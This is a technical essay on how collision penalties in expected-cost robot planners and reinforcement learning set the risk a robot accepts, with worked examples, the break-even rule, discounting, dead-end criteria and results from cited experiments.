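# Collision penalties in expected-cost planners: how a robot comes to accept near-certain collision

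## How a planner trades cost against collisions

A robot crossing a room can often choose between a short route that passes close to an obstacle and a longer one that goes around it. No robot moves exactly as commanded, because wheels slip, air currents push a drone sideways and position estimates are a little off. The short route is therefore more likely to end in a collision. Ono, Williams and Blackmore (2013) simulated such a case in *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk*. A vehicle could head straight for its goal through a narrow passage between a wall and an obstacle, or detour around the obstacle's other side. The straight route cost 1.21 in the units of the simulation. Two versions of the detour cost 3.64 and 3.84, and the higher-cost version was safer.

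A planner is the program that selects the robot's route. In a common design, it adds up costs such as time, energy or distance, counts a collision as one more cost, and selects the plan with the lowest total on average. The designer sets the cost of a collision, called the penalty, but does not set an acceptable level of risk. The risk the planner takes depends on the penalty, the other costs and where the obstacles are.

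### States, actions and policies

The standard model for these problems is the Markov decision process (MDP), which came out of operations research in the 1950s. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a cost for each step. "Markov" means those probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there.

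*Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration* (Ono, Pavone and colleagues, 2014) includes a path-planning simulation in which the state is the vehicle's cell on a 100-by-100 grid. Each action commands a move of up to five cells. A random disturbance with a standard deviation of 1.67 cells then shifts the vehicle from its intended position. The cost of each step is proportional to the length of the commanded move, and the run lasts 50 steps.

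Much of the literature uses rewards to maximise instead of costs to minimise, where a reward is a cost with the sign reversed. This is most common in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from trial runs and does not need to know the probabilities beforehand.

A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. LaValle (2020), in *Uncertainty in predictability*, explains that a robot needs a policy rather than a fixed list of moves because nobody can predict the future states, and the robot may have to respond to whichever one occurs. Two runs of the same policy can follow different paths and have different total costs.

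To compare policies, the planner needs one number for each, usually the expected cost. LaValle's *The cost of a feedback plan* (2020) defines this as the sum of the total costs of all possible histories of states, actions and chance events, with each cost weighted by the probability of its history. A policy that costs 3 in nine runs out of ten and 13 in the tenth has an expected cost of 4, although no single run costs 4. According to LaValle's chapter *Sequential Decision Theory* (2020), the purpose is to reduce the average cost over many executions of the plan on the same problem.

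An expected cost includes a rare catastrophe in proportion to its probability, provided the designer gave the catastrophe a cost. Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (2020) argue in *Reinforcement Learning of Risk-Constrained Policies in Markov Decision Processes* that maximising expected payoff ignores low-probability catastrophes. This criticism is fair only where the designer gave the catastrophe no cost, or too small a one.

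A failure state is a state the robot must not enter, such as a position inside an obstacle. Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, make these states terminal, so control ends when the robot enters one. Brázdil and colleagues likewise make them sinks, which the robot never leaves and where it collects nothing further, for instance because it has been destroyed. A policy's probability of failure is the chance that a run enters a failure state.

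### The objective

Write C for the total of the ordinary step costs in a run, and F for an indicator that equals 1 if the run fails and 0 if it does not. With a penalty c for failure, the planner looks for the policy that minimises

E[C + c·F] = E[C] + c × (probability of failure),

where E stands for the average over everything that chance may do. The equality holds because the average of a quantity that is always 0 or 1 is the probability that it is 1. Geibel and Wysotzki prove this for MDPs: if every failing run incurs a cost of 1 exactly once, and every other run incurs none, the expected sum of that cost is the probability of failure. Multiplying it by c puts risk into the same units as distance or fuel.

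This minimisation is unconstrained, so no policy is excluded beforehand for being too dangerous. The planner will choose a policy that collides in every run if its ordinary costs are low enough, as happened in an experiment by Ono, Williams and Blackmore. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with the constrained problem, in which only policies within stated limits are eligible. A planner can, for example, bound the probability of failure and search for the lowest-cost policy that respects the bound.

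Penalties are nevertheless the usual approach. Ono, Williams and Blackmore wrote that most MDP algorithms balance performance and risk by attaching a large negative utility to failure.

### Working backwards

Even a small MDP has far too many policies for a planner to try one by one. Dynamic programming avoids this search by starting at the end. LaValle gives a short argument for why this works in *The cost of a feedback plan*. A policy that is optimal from the start must also be optimal from every state it may visit, because if a continuation from one of those states had a lower cost, switching to it would lower the cost of the whole policy. The planner can therefore settle the last decision first, for every state in which the robot might face it, and then move to the decision before it.

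Take a robot with two moves to make. It can swing wide, at a cost of 3 for the first move and 2 for the second, with no risk. Or it can approach a gap beside the obstacle, at a cost of 1. The approach leaves it lined up with the gap with probability 0.8 and off-centre with probability 0.2. From either position it can drive through the gap at a cost of 1, or back out and go around at a cost of 5. A collision ends the run, and the designer has set the penalty at 20. The second move comes first:

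| Position after the first move | Action | Step cost | Probability of collision | Expected cost with c = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lined up | Drive through | 1 | 0.05 | 1 + 0.05 × 20 = 2 |
| Lined up | Back out | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Off-centre | Drive through | 1 | 0.40 | 1 + 0.40 × 20 = 9 |
| Off-centre | Back out | 5 | 0 | 5 |

For the rest of the run, the lowest expected cost is 2 if the robot is lined up and drives through, and 5 if it is off-centre and backs out. Only these two values are needed to evaluate the first move. Approaching the gap has an expected cost of 1 + 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 5 = 3.6, while swinging wide has a cost of 5. The optimal policy is therefore to approach the gap, then drive through if lined up and back out if not.

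No fixed list of moves has an expected cost as low. "Approach, then drive through regardless" has an expected cost of 4.4, because it sends the robot into the gap even from the off-centre position.

The policy fails with probability 0.8 × 0.05, or 4%. This figure was not an input, and the planner never had to compute it. If the designer lowers the penalty to 5 without changing the robot, the room or the odds of a collision in the gap, driving through from off-centre has an expected cost of 3. This is lower than the expected cost of backing out, so the planner drives through and the probability of failure rises to 12%.

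For longer problems, the planner repeats this calculation at every step. For each available action, it adds the cost of the step to the probability-weighted average of the lowest expected costs from the states that may follow. The smallest of these sums is the lowest expected cost from the current state. Ono, Pavone and colleagues ran this recursion for a simulated Mars landing with four million states at each time step.

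### Paying once or paying at every step

In the worked example, a collision incurs the penalty once and ends the run. Designers often set up navigation problems this way. In the Mars rover problem of *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018), a rover crosses a grid on which the shorter path has more rocks beside it. Each step has a small cost, and crashing into a rock ends the run with a single penalty. *Risk-aware UAV-UGV Rendezvous with Chance-Constrained Markov Decision Process* (2022), on meetings between a drone and a ground vehicle, measures risk in the same way, assigning a cost of one to the transition into the failure state and zero to every other transition.

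However, ending the run at a collision also removes whatever the rest of the trip would have cost, since a crashed robot uses no more battery. Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, warn that a planner which averages over safe and unsafe runs together can exploit low-cost unsafe ones. In their minimal example, the planner chooses once between an action that costs nothing and always ends in the unsafe state, and one that costs 1 and ends safely half the time. If a one-off penalty c is added for ending unsafely, the first action has an expected cost of c and the second has an expected cost of 1 + c/2. The action that always fails therefore has the lower expected cost for any penalty below 2.

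Other designers charge the penalty for every time step that the robot spends inside an obstacle. The MDP planner that Ono, Williams and Blackmore built for comparison with their own method minimises

E[ Σ ( u_x² + u_y² + c·I(x) ) ],

where the sum runs over the time steps, u_x and u_y are the two components of the commanded velocity, and I(x) is 1 if the vehicle's position x lies in an obstacle and 0 otherwise. Nothing in this formula stops the vehicle when it hits something. The obstacle is expensive ground, and a vehicle can enter it, cross it and come out on the far side having paid c for each step inside.

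The penalty now multiplies a different quantity. Let N be the number of time steps that a run spends in collision. The planner minimises E[C] + c·E[N], and

E[N] = (probability of failure) × (average number of steps in collision, among the runs that fail).

E[N], the expected number of steps in collision, equals the probability of failure only if each failing run spends exactly one step in collision. Otherwise it is larger, and ranking routes by E[N] can reverse their order by probability of failure. Suppose two routes have equal ordinary costs and the penalty c is 10 per step in collision. On the first, one run in ten clips a corner of the obstacle for a single step. On the second, one run in fifty gets pushed into the obstacle and needs ten steps to cross it. The per-step penalty adds 1 to the expected cost of the first route and 2 to that of the second, so the planner selects the first,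 which collides five times as often. A one-off penalty of 10 for each failing run would add 1 and 0.2, so the planner would select the second.

With a per-step penalty, the total penalty for a collision also depends on the length of the time step. If a designer halves the time step and leaves c unchanged, a vehicle that takes two seconds to cross an obstacle incurs twice the total penalty for the same collision.

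The probability of failure is at most the expected count, E[N]. The probability that at least one of several events occurs is never more than the sum of their probabilities, a rule known as Boole's inequality or the union bound. Here the events are "in collision at step 1", "in collision at step 2" and so on, and their probabilities add up to E[N]. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) use the rule to show that a suitable limit on the expected count guarantees a limit on the probability. They stress that the two requirements are not equivalent, because the reverse does not hold.

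The gap between the expected number of steps in collision and the probability of failure depends on how long collisions last. Ono, Pavone and colleagues measured both on their grid with five obstacles, running each of three policies 10,000 times to estimate the probability of failure. For the riskiest policy, the expected number of steps in collision was 0.0870 and the probability of failure was 8.05%, so a failing run spent about 1.1 steps in an obstacle on average. The figures were 0.0095 and 0.81% for the next policy, and 0.0009 and 0.06% for the safest. The relative gap was larger for the safest policy, but its estimated probability of failure is based on only six failures. They also cite a result that the gap shrinks with the square of the allowed risk if failures at different time steps are independent. That assumption is weakest for a path that cuts straight across an obstacle, because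 a vehicle inside the obstacle at one step will probably still be inside it at the next.

In a model where runs continue after a collision, a designer can get the exact collision probability by adding a two-valued variable to the state that records whether the run has already entered the unsafe set, as Schmid and colleagues describe. The planner can then apply the penalty only on the first entry. Many formulations also discount later costs by multiplying the cost of step t by γ^t, with γ slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a collision at step 100 adds only about 37% of the stated penalty, which is why Geibel and Wysotzki set the discount factor to 1 when they compute risk.

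Per-step penalties are still used in practice partly because they are easier to learn from. Mestres and colleagues found that learning tended to stall when the program was told only whether the whole run had stayed safe, possibly because that signal is so sparse, and they used a cost at every step in their experiments. Some designs combine both kinds of penalty. Mestres and colleagues compared their drone controller with a standard learner that received penalties for entering an obstacle's safety margin, or for being on course to enter it within half a second, and a further penalty at the end of the run for an actual collision.

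## The penalty as a price on collision

### The break-even rule

Suppose a robot can take a safe route that costs S or a risky one that costs d less. The risky route adds a probability p of collision, and a collision incurs a one-off penalty c. The expected cost of the risky route is S − d + p·c, which is below S whenever

p < d/c.

The ratio d/c is the break-even probability, also known as the indifference point. The planner takes the risky route if the added risk is below it and the safe route if the added risk is above it. When the risky route saves 5 units, the rule gives these thresholds:

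| Penalty c | Break-even probability | Risk the planner accepts to save 5 units |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 5/1000 | up to 0.5% |
| 100 | 5/100 | up to 5% |
| 10 | 5/10 | up to 50% |
| 1 | 5/1 | any, including certain collision |

In the last row the ratio is above 1, which is higher than any probability, so even a route that collides every time has a lower cost than the safe route. Its cost is S − 5 + 1, which is 4 less than S.

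In the earlier example of the gap beside the obstacle, backing out cost 4 more than driving through, so the break-even probability was 20% with a penalty of 20 and 80% with a penalty of 5. The off-centre robot's risk was 40%, so it drove into the gap only with the lower penalty. Approaching the gap, and then backing out if off-centre, saves 2.2 on average compared with swinging wide but fails 4% of the time, so it is worthwhile only if the penalty is below 2.2/0.04, or 55.

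Dividing a route's saving by its added risk gives the penalty at which it ties with the safer route. In the simulated room with the narrow passage, Ono and colleagues allowed a 10% risk for the straight route and 1% for the detour. If each plan used all the risk it was allowed, the straight route saved 2.43 units for nine percentage points of extra risk, so the two tie at a penalty of 27. The same calculation works for any driving reward with published penalties.

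Only the ratio of the penalty to the other costs matters. Multiplying the penalty and every other cost by 1,000 changes no decision, so "a penalty of 100" means little without knowing the cost per metre or second. For example, Ono and colleagues ran their MDP planner 100 times with the obstacle in a random place and a penalty of 1 for each step in collision. In all 100 runs, the planner chose the straight diagonal path, with a collision probability of 1. They explain that the penalty was smaller than the cost saved by going through the obstacle.

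Whether a penalty of 1 is small depends on the unit of velocity, because the other cost was the squared velocity summed over ten steps. Crossing a square from corner to corner in ten equal steps costs 0.2 if velocity is in sides of the square per step, and 2,000 if it is in grid cells per step, with 100 cells to a side. If velocity were measured in sides, a penalty of 1 would exceed the added cost of any detour around the obstacle, so the reported collisions imply a smaller unit, such as the cell.

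### The argument for certain collision, premise by premise

The extreme case is a short argument:

1. The planner selects the plan with the lowest expected cost.
2. A failure adds a finite cost c.
3. Avoiding failure costs d more than a plan that is certain to fail.
4. d is greater than c.
5. Therefore the plan that is certain to fail has a lower expected cost than any plan that avoids failure, and the planner will not select a safe one.

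The conclusion follows by arithmetic, so anyone who wants to escape it has to reject a premise.

Meggendorfer, in *Risk-Aware Stochastic Shortest Path*, objects that expectation is "oblivious to the incurred risk" and instead minimises conditional value-at-risk, the average cost over a chosen share of the worst runs. This makes a planner more cautious. Suppose ordinary costs are fixed, the safe route costs S, and the risky route saves 5 but has a 2% chance of a collision, which carries a penalty of 100. The risky route's expected cost is S − 5 + 2, so an expected-cost planner takes it. Among the worst tenth of runs, however, one in five is a collision, so the average cost is S − 5 + 20 and a planner that minimises this average takes the safe route. It takes the risky route only when the chance of collision is below 0.5%, compared with 5% for the expected-cost planner.

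But caution of this kind has no effect when the penalty is 1. In every run, the colliding route then costs S − 4 and the safe route costs S. Because neither cost varies, the worst tenth of runs is the same as the rest, and any measure that prefers a lower certain cost to a higher one selects the collision. Risk aversion moves the threshold for gambles, but it can't make up for a penalty smaller than the saving.

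The cost of avoiding failure depends on the map and on which actions the designer gave the robot. Suppose the robot can stop safely and call for help at a total cost of g. A plan that is certain to collide costs at least c, so if g is below c, the planner will never choose certain collision from a state where stopping is possible. It may still choose a plan with a small chance of collision, since that can cost less than stopping. Some robots also have no safe way to stop. A drone has to land somewhere, and a car that stops in a fast lane risks a different collision.

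A designer can't check the remaining claim, that d exceeds c, by looking at the penalty alone, because d depends on the problem the planner faces. It may also grow after the designer has set c, for example when somebody closes a door and the detour gets longer. But if c accurately measures the harm, the robot is right to accept the collision. For example, it should scuff a cardboard box if doing so saves an hour.

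### Crashing to end the run

So far, the benefit of colliding has been a shorter route. If a collision also ends the run, the planner counts no further costs, so colliding can have the lowest expected cost even without a shortcut.

Suppose a robot has 30 steps left at a cost of 1 each, and crashing carries a single penalty of 20. Driving on costs 30 and crashing at once costs 20, so the planner crashes at once. With 15 steps left it would drive on, so the penalty prevents the crash only when the robot starts close enough to its goal. To rule out such crashes, the penalty must exceed the remaining cost from every state the robot may reach.

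Even that is too low if the trip is risky. Suppose driving on costs 30 and still ends in a collision with probability q. Its expected cost is 30 + q·c, which is below the penalty c only if c exceeds 30/(1 − q). With q at 20%, the penalty has to exceed 37.5. The threshold of 2 in the minimal example by Schmid and colleagues comes from the same formula, with a cost of 1 and a failure probability of one half.

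A designer can also remove the saving directly by adding the cost of the unfinished trip to the penalty. A crash with 30 steps to go then has a cost of 50. Per-step penalties don't have this problem in a model where the run continues after a collision, because the vehicle still accumulates its ordinary costs.

### The grid world in Russell and Norvig's textbook

Many students first learn about this effect from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. The numbers here come from the chapter *Making Complex Decisions* in the third edition. Other editions give different limits.

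The world is a grid four squares wide and three high. The agent starts in the bottom left corner, square (1,1), and a wall fills square (2,2). Two squares end the run. Square (4,3), in the top right corner, gives a reward of +1, and square (4,2), directly below it, gives −1. A move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1. An agent that bumps into a wall stays where it is. Every other square gives a reward R on each visit, so a negative R is a penalty for each step.

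Leaving by the losing exit scores 2 units less than leaving by the winning one. This gap acts as the penalty. Russell and Norvig keep it fixed and change only R. The probabilities below follow from the rules of movement, with R = −2 for the last row. Square (3,1) is on the bottom row, at the start of the shortcut past the losing exit.

| Reward per step, R | Optimal behaviour | Chance of the losing exit from the start | Chance from (3,1) |
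|---|---|---|---|
| −0.0221 to 0 | Moves directly away from the losing exit when beside it, even into a wall | 0 | 0 |
| −0.04 | Takes the long way round from (3,1) | 1.4% | 2.6% |
| −0.4278 to −0.0850 | Takes the shortcut from (3,1) | 2.7% | 13.5% |
| below −1.6284 | Heads for the nearest exit | 89% | 99% |

The losing exit is four moves from the start and the winning exit is five. When the penalty per step is 2, the penalty for the extra move equals the difference in value between the exits, and the agent aims for the losing exit. It reaches the winning exit in 11% of runs, only by slipping.

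At (3,2), the square next to the losing exit, heading for the winning exit and stepping into the losing one are nearly equal in value at the edge of the harshest range. In *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1* (Gao, 2021), the agent heads for the winning exit from there, but solving the equations for that square shows that this is optimal only down to about R = −1.65. Below that, the agent steps into the losing exit from (3,2) as well. The printed ranges also have gaps, and the textbook leaves six further optimal policies as an exercise.

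In *MDP*, Hahsler solves a version of the same world in which the final move into an exit has no step cost. This removes exactly one step cost from every finished run, so the ranking of policies that finish stays the same. At −0.04 per step, the optimal actions match the textbook's.

Gao concludes that, in general, the better the conditions, the more conservative the policy. A deadline, much like harsh conditions, makes the policy riskier. According to the textbook, an agent at (3,1) with only three moves left has to head straight for the winning exit to have any chance of reaching it, so the shortcut is optimal. With 100 moves left, it has time for the safe route. If R is positive, the agent earns a reward for each step and avoids both exits forever. Similarly, a robot given a small reward for ordinary operation would be very safe but would never reach its destination.

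### Discounted penalties

Discounting raises the break-even probability. At a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a penalty of 100 counts as about 37 when it lies 100 steps ahead. If the robot saves 5 units now by risking a collision 100 steps later, the break-even probability is 5/37, or about 14%, compared with 5% without discounting. From about 300 steps ahead, the penalty counts as less than 5, so the planner accepts a certain collision to save 5 units now.

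This matters most when the saving comes early and the danger late, as when a robot skips a battery charge at the start of a long mission. Discounting also favors plans that postpone a collision. A collision at step 200 carries a lower discounted penalty than one at step 100, although the damage to the robot is the same.

Discounting, however, limits how much a robot can save by crashing at once. At a cost of 1 per step and a factor of 0.99, all future steps together cost at most 1/(1 − 0.99), or 100, however long the trip. If the collision penalty is above 100, an immediate crash therefore adds more cost than it saves by ending the step costs. *Making Complex Decisions* gives this limit as a main reason to discount, because it keeps sums over endless runs finite so that planners can compare them.

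Gao mentions a reading on which the lower penalty isn't a mistake. A discount factor of 0.9 can stand for a 10% chance that the process stops before the next step. On that reading, a factor of 0.99 per step means that the run has a 63% chance of ending for some unrelated reason within 100 steps, and a collision that would have come after the end should carry no penalty. This is a good argument if the robot really does lose 1% of its missions per step to other causes. But for most robots the designer picked 0.99 because the algorithm converges well with it, and then the discount only cuts the penalty more the further away the collision is.

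### Making the penalty infinite

If the problem is that the collision penalty c is finite, a natural fix is to make it infinite. The break-even probability d/c is then zero, so no saving justifies any added risk.

An infinite collision penalty works as intended when some plan completes the task with no risk of collision. The planner rejects every risky plan and selects the lowest-cost safe one. But risk-free plans are rare outside grid worlds. Ono and colleagues note that zero risk is often impossible to guarantee, because there is usually a small chance of a disturbance large enough to push the vehicle into an obstacle. If every plan that moves the robot carries some risk and standing still carries none, standing still is the only plan with a finite cost, so the planner leaves the robot parked however valuable the trip is.

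A very large finite penalty can also keep the robot in its dock. Suppose a missed delivery costs 50, the trip costs 10 and the chance of collision on the way is 0.1%. With a collision penalty of c, the trip has an expected cost of 10 + 0.001c, which is lower than the cost of staying put only if c is below 40,000. If a designer sets the penalty at a million to be safe, the trip's expected cost rises to 1,010 and the robot never leaves.

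A robot already in the air or on a stairway may have no risk-free plan, and then an infinite penalty gives no guidance. Any positive probability times infinity is infinity, so a plan that crashes once in a million runs has the same expected cost as one that crashes every time.

### Safest first, then cheapest

Researchers in probabilistic planning have also encountered this problem. In their standard model, the stochastic shortest path problem, they look for the policy that reaches a goal at the lowest expected cost, and they assume that some policy reaches the goal with certainty. A dead end is a state from which no policy can reach the goal, such as the bottom of a staircase for a robot on wheels. If every policy has some chance of reaching a dead end, and the cost grows without limit while the robot is stuck there, every policy has an infinite expected cost.

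Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, use the example of climbers on Mount Everest. Every route carries some risk of death, and the climbers may assign death an infinite penalty, yet some routes are plainly better than others. Under the criterion they propose, the planner first finds the policies with the highest probability of reaching the goal, then chooses among them the one with the lowest expected cost over successful runs. Teichteil-Königsbuch uses the same ordering in *Stochastic Safest and Shortest Path Problems*.

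The planner first computes the best achievable probability of success from each state and keeps only the actions that preserve it. It then reweights the outcome probabilities to describe only successful runs. Suppose an action leads to two states with equal probability, and the robot can reach the goal from them with probability 0.9 and 0.3. Three quarters of the successful runs go through the better state, so its weight becomes 0.75 and the other's 0.25. This reweighting removes dead ends from the model, so the planner can find the policy with the lowest expected cost by the ordinary method of working backwards from the goal.

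Ranking plans first by their probability of success also gets the robot out of its dock. Staying there has no chance of reaching the goal, so it ranks last, whereas a planner that minimised the probability of an accident would rank it first. The two objectives are easy to confuse because in many models every run ends either at the goal or in a failure state, so maximising the probability of success is the same as minimising the probability of failure. The objectives differ once the robot can stay where it is.

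The drawback of the strict order is that the planner accepts any finite increase in cost for even the smallest gain in the probability of success. If one policy succeeds in 99.9% of runs at a cost of 10, and another in 99.9001% at a cost of 10,000, the planner selects the second. A warehouse operator would not accept that trade, though a climber might.

A planner that ignores the costs of failed runs can favour a policy that incurs high costs before it gets stuck. Suppose two policies both succeed 90% of the time. One costs 10 when it succeeds and 100 when it fails, and the other costs 11 and 2. A planner that counts only successes selects the first, although its average cost over all runs is 19 and the other's is 10.1. *Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems* (2026) describes a criterion that avoids this, minimum cost given maximum probability. It still puts the probability of success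 first, but it counts the cost of a failing run up to the point where the goal is out of reach. An added action for giving up ends the run there. Trevizan, Teichteil-Königsbuch and Thiébaux, in *Efficient solutions for stochastic shortest path problems with dead ends*, judged that earlier attempts to combine the two aims lacked either theoretical robustness or practical efficiency.

### Finite prices for dead ends

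Kolobov and colleagues also consider the case where failure has a finite penalty. In their example, a traveller has an expensive ticket to a concert in another city. A business jet would almost certainly arrive in time, but a regular flight with a layover may well not. Missing the concert costs no more than the ticket, so the traveller should book the regular flight and accept the risk.

This is hard to model, partly because the planner isn't given a list of dead ends. *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability* (2024), which treats failures as dead ends, finds them by solving a separate problem in which only reaching the goal counts. A state is a dead end if the maximum probability of reaching the goal from it is zero.

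For another, a flat price D for entering a dead end produces an oddity. Kolobov and colleagues imagine a state with a single action, which costs ε(D + 1) and leads to the goal with a small probability ε and to a dead end otherwise. The expected cost from this state is

ε(D + 1) + (1 − ε)D = D + ε.

So a state with some chance of reaching the goal is rated worse than a state with none, and raising D doesn't help, because the gap is always ε. The proposed solution is to end the run whenever the expected cost of reaching the goal is D or more, in which case the agent incurs a penalty of D. This is equivalent to adding an action, available in every state, that costs D and ends the run. Standard algorithms can then solve the problem.

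In this model, the planner can stop the mission, so the robot doesn't have to crash to end the run. However, the model assigns the same penalty to stopping as to being stuck in a dead end. A designer who thinks a collision is worse than an abandoned delivery needs a separate penalty for each.

Kolobov and colleagues prove that there is always a finite threshold above which the planner behaves as if D were infinite. Its optimal policies are then exactly those that maximize the probability of success first and minimize cost second. The break-even rule suggests why. With finitely many states and actions, there is a smallest nonzero difference in failure probability between the relevant policies, and a largest saving in cost. If no policy saves more than 5 units and every nonzero difference in risk is at least 0.1 percentage points, any penalty above 5,000 is enough.

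Below the threshold there is no such guarantee. In their example, one action costs 1 but leads to a dead end half the time, while another costs 3 and always reaches the goal. With a penalty of D = 4, both have an expected cost of 3. The first action saves 2, and dividing that by the penalty gives one half, which equals the added risk, so the planner may select either action.

Kolobov and colleagues know of no principled way to choose D, but they think a sufficient value is usually easy to guess by inspecting the problem. In their experiments on 21 benchmark problems, D = 500 always gave a policy that was optimal under both criteria, and solving the finite version was at least ten times faster than solving the infinite one. Ono and colleagues, however, think heavy penalties often make a planner overly conservative.

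I think both are right, because they want different things. Someone who wants the safest policy loses nothing by setting the penalty far higher than necessary. A designer who would accept a 1% risk to save an hour can't use a penalty above the threshold, because the planner would then eliminate the last fraction of a percent of avoidable risk, however much time that took on a given map.

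## Why the same penalty gives different risks

The break-even probability depends on the cost of a detour, so a robot that uses the same penalty in many places will accept a different risk in each.

### One hundred obstacle positions

Ono and colleagues measured these differences in the experiment that also produced the certain collisions at a penalty of 1. A vehicle has ten time steps to cross a unit square from one corner to the opposite one. A square obstacle with sides of 0.6 lies in between, at a random position that changes from run to run. The planner divides the unit square into 100 by 100 cells and commands a velocity at each step, and a random disturbance with a standard deviation of 0.01, or one cell, pushes the vehicle off course. The cost is again the squared velocity plus c for each step in the obstacle. They ran 100 simulations with each of three penalties:

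| Penalty per step, c | Path length (mean and standard deviation) | Lowest probability of failure | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 ± 0.00 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 1.54 ± 0.05 | 9.6% | 37.5% | 100% |
| 100 | 1.57 ± 0.06 | 0.9% | 3.1% | 12.15% |

A path of length 1.41 is the straight diagonal. With a penalty of 10, the planner drove straight through some obstacles and went around others, although the vehicle, the disturbance and the penalty were the same in every run. Collision was certain in at most 30 of the 100 runs, because the mean risk was 37.5% and no run had a risk below 9.6%.

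With a penalty of 100, the planner never drove straight through the obstacle, but the riskiest run was still about 13 times as likely to fail as the safest. A designer who wanted to limit the risk to 1% would have succeeded for some obstacle positions but exceeded the limit by a factor of three on average. Ono and colleagues conclude that a larger penalty is likely to suppress crossings but does not guarantee it. Their own planner takes a risk bound as an input, so it has to go around the obstacle wherever it is.

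They also concede that the MDP planner is particularly useful to someone who cares mainly about the cost of failure rather than its probability. If c is the true cost of a collision, it makes sense to accept more risk where avoiding the obstacle has a higher cost, so such a user should want the spread of risks in the table. The spread is a defect only for a user who wanted a particular probability of collision.

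### What moving the obstacle changes

The obstacle's position alone can change how much a detour adds to the path's cost. Suppose the direct line runs along one diagonal of the square and the obstacle's centre lies on the other. The shortest way around is then two straight legs that meet at a corner of the obstacle. If this corner is a distance h from the direct line, the detour has a squared length of 2 + 4h². In ten equal steps, the detour costs (2 + 4h²)/10 and the direct line costs 2/10, so the detour adds 0.4h².

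The last column below gives the penalty at which crossing and avoiding have equal cost. The figures ignore the disturbance, and the step counts are approximate.

| Position of the obstacle | h | Length of the detour | Added cost of the detour | Steps in the obstacle on the direct line | Penalty per step at which the two tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the square | 0.42 | 1.65 | 0.072 | 6 | 0.012 |
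| Halfway to the corner | 0.28 | 1.52 | 0.032 | 4 | 0.008 |
| Pushed into the corner | 0.14 | 1.44 | 0.008 | 2 | 0.004 |

Moving the obstacle from the centre into the corner cuts the cost of avoiding it to a ninth and the time a crossing vehicle spends inside it to a third. The penalty needed to prevent a crossing therefore falls to a third, from 0.012 to 0.004. With any penalty between these values, the vehicle goes through an obstacle in the centre but around one in the corner. The row for c = 10 shows the same pattern at a different scale.

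The same geometry explains why the risk varies even when the vehicle always goes around. More clearance makes the detour longer, so the planner adds clearance until any more would increase the detour cost by more than it reduces the expected penalty. Because the detour cost grows with the square of h, an extra hundredth of clearance adds three times as much cost at h = 0.42 as at h = 0.14. The planner therefore leaves less room around the central obstacle and accepts a higher risk there.

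With a one-off penalty, the penalty at which the two plans have equal cost would differ between the obstacle positions by a factor of nine instead of three. A crossing would add c to a plan's cost however long it took, so this penalty would equal the whole added cost of the detour, which is 0.072 for the central obstacle and 0.008 for the one in the corner.

### The missing unit

The penalties in the geometric example are far smaller than those in the experiment because they are calculated on the assumption that velocity is measured in sides of the square per step. On that scale, the cost of a path of length 1.57 is only about 0.05 higher than that of the direct line, which is too small a difference to explain the crossings at c = 1.

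The planner must therefore have used a smaller unit, which Ono and colleagues do not give, but their results narrow it down. If a side of the square is n units long, all path costs and the penalties at which crossing and avoiding tie grow by a factor of n². For c = 10 to produce crossings in some positions and detours in others, it must lie between 0.004n² and 0.012n², which puts n between about 29 and 50. The other two rows are consistent with that range.

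The grid cell does not fit the results, though it is the natural guess. With 100 cells to a side, the two plans have equal expected cost at penalties between 40 and 120, so at c = 10 the robot would have crossed in every run. This calculation assumes equal steps and no disturbance, and the limits on n are rough, but the cell is too far outside them for this to change the conclusion.

If a designer copied the penalty of 100 into a planner that measures velocity in side lengths of the square, the penalty would weigh roughly 800 to 2,500 times as much relative to the cost of a detour as it did in the experiment.

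The experiment was also limited to three penalties, each ten times the last, so it does not show at what penalty the crossings stop. Ono and colleagues kept the MDP small enough to solve by simplifying the vehicle's dynamics so that it reaches any commanded velocity instantly. They simulated their own planner with a vehicle that has momentum, so the two sets of figures come from different problems.

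Besides passing through the obstacle, the vehicle can cut a corner between two time steps without penalty, because the formula checks its position only at the ten steps. Ono and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own planner's paths and point to a method that corrects it by tightening the constraints.

These limits matter to anyone who wants to use the percentages, but they don't affect the main finding, which follows from the break-even rule and would appear with any unit.

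### Fixed penalties in reinforcement learning

A planner that has all the probabilities can at least compute the risk of a policy after finding it. In reinforcement learning, the designer has to train the robot before finding out what a penalty does.

In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", to run in a wide circle. The safe region was narrower than the circle and had no walls, so leaving it only added to a safety cost. With a fixed penalty of 1 on that cost, the ant earned its reward but incurred huge safety costs. With a penalty of 5, it kept the costs down but never learned to earn any reward. A good value, if there was one, was probably between 1 and 5, but a designer could not have known that from the task description.

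*Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* has a comparison across six simulated robots, which swim, hop, walk or run. The aim was to protect the motors by keeping average torque below 25%. That isn't a collision, but the trade-off has the same form. Each robot trained on a million samples with a fixed penalty on torque, and again with a penalty that the program adjusted during training to meet the limit. Each cell gives the average torque and then the reward:

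| Robot | No penalty | Penalty of 0.1 | Penalty of 100 | Adjusted penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 30.4%, 94.4 | 32.8%, 16.5 | 2.4%, 11.7 | 24%, 72.7 |
| Walker2d | 24.6%, 3364.1 | 13.6%, 823.5 | 17.8%, 266.1 | 25.2%, 591.6 |
| Hopper | 31.5%, 2610.7 | 15.7%, 865.9 | 14.3%, 329.4 | 26%, 1138.5 |
| Humanoid | 28.6%, 617.1 | 28.5%, 1151.8 | 30.5%, 119.4 | 24.3%, 606.1 |
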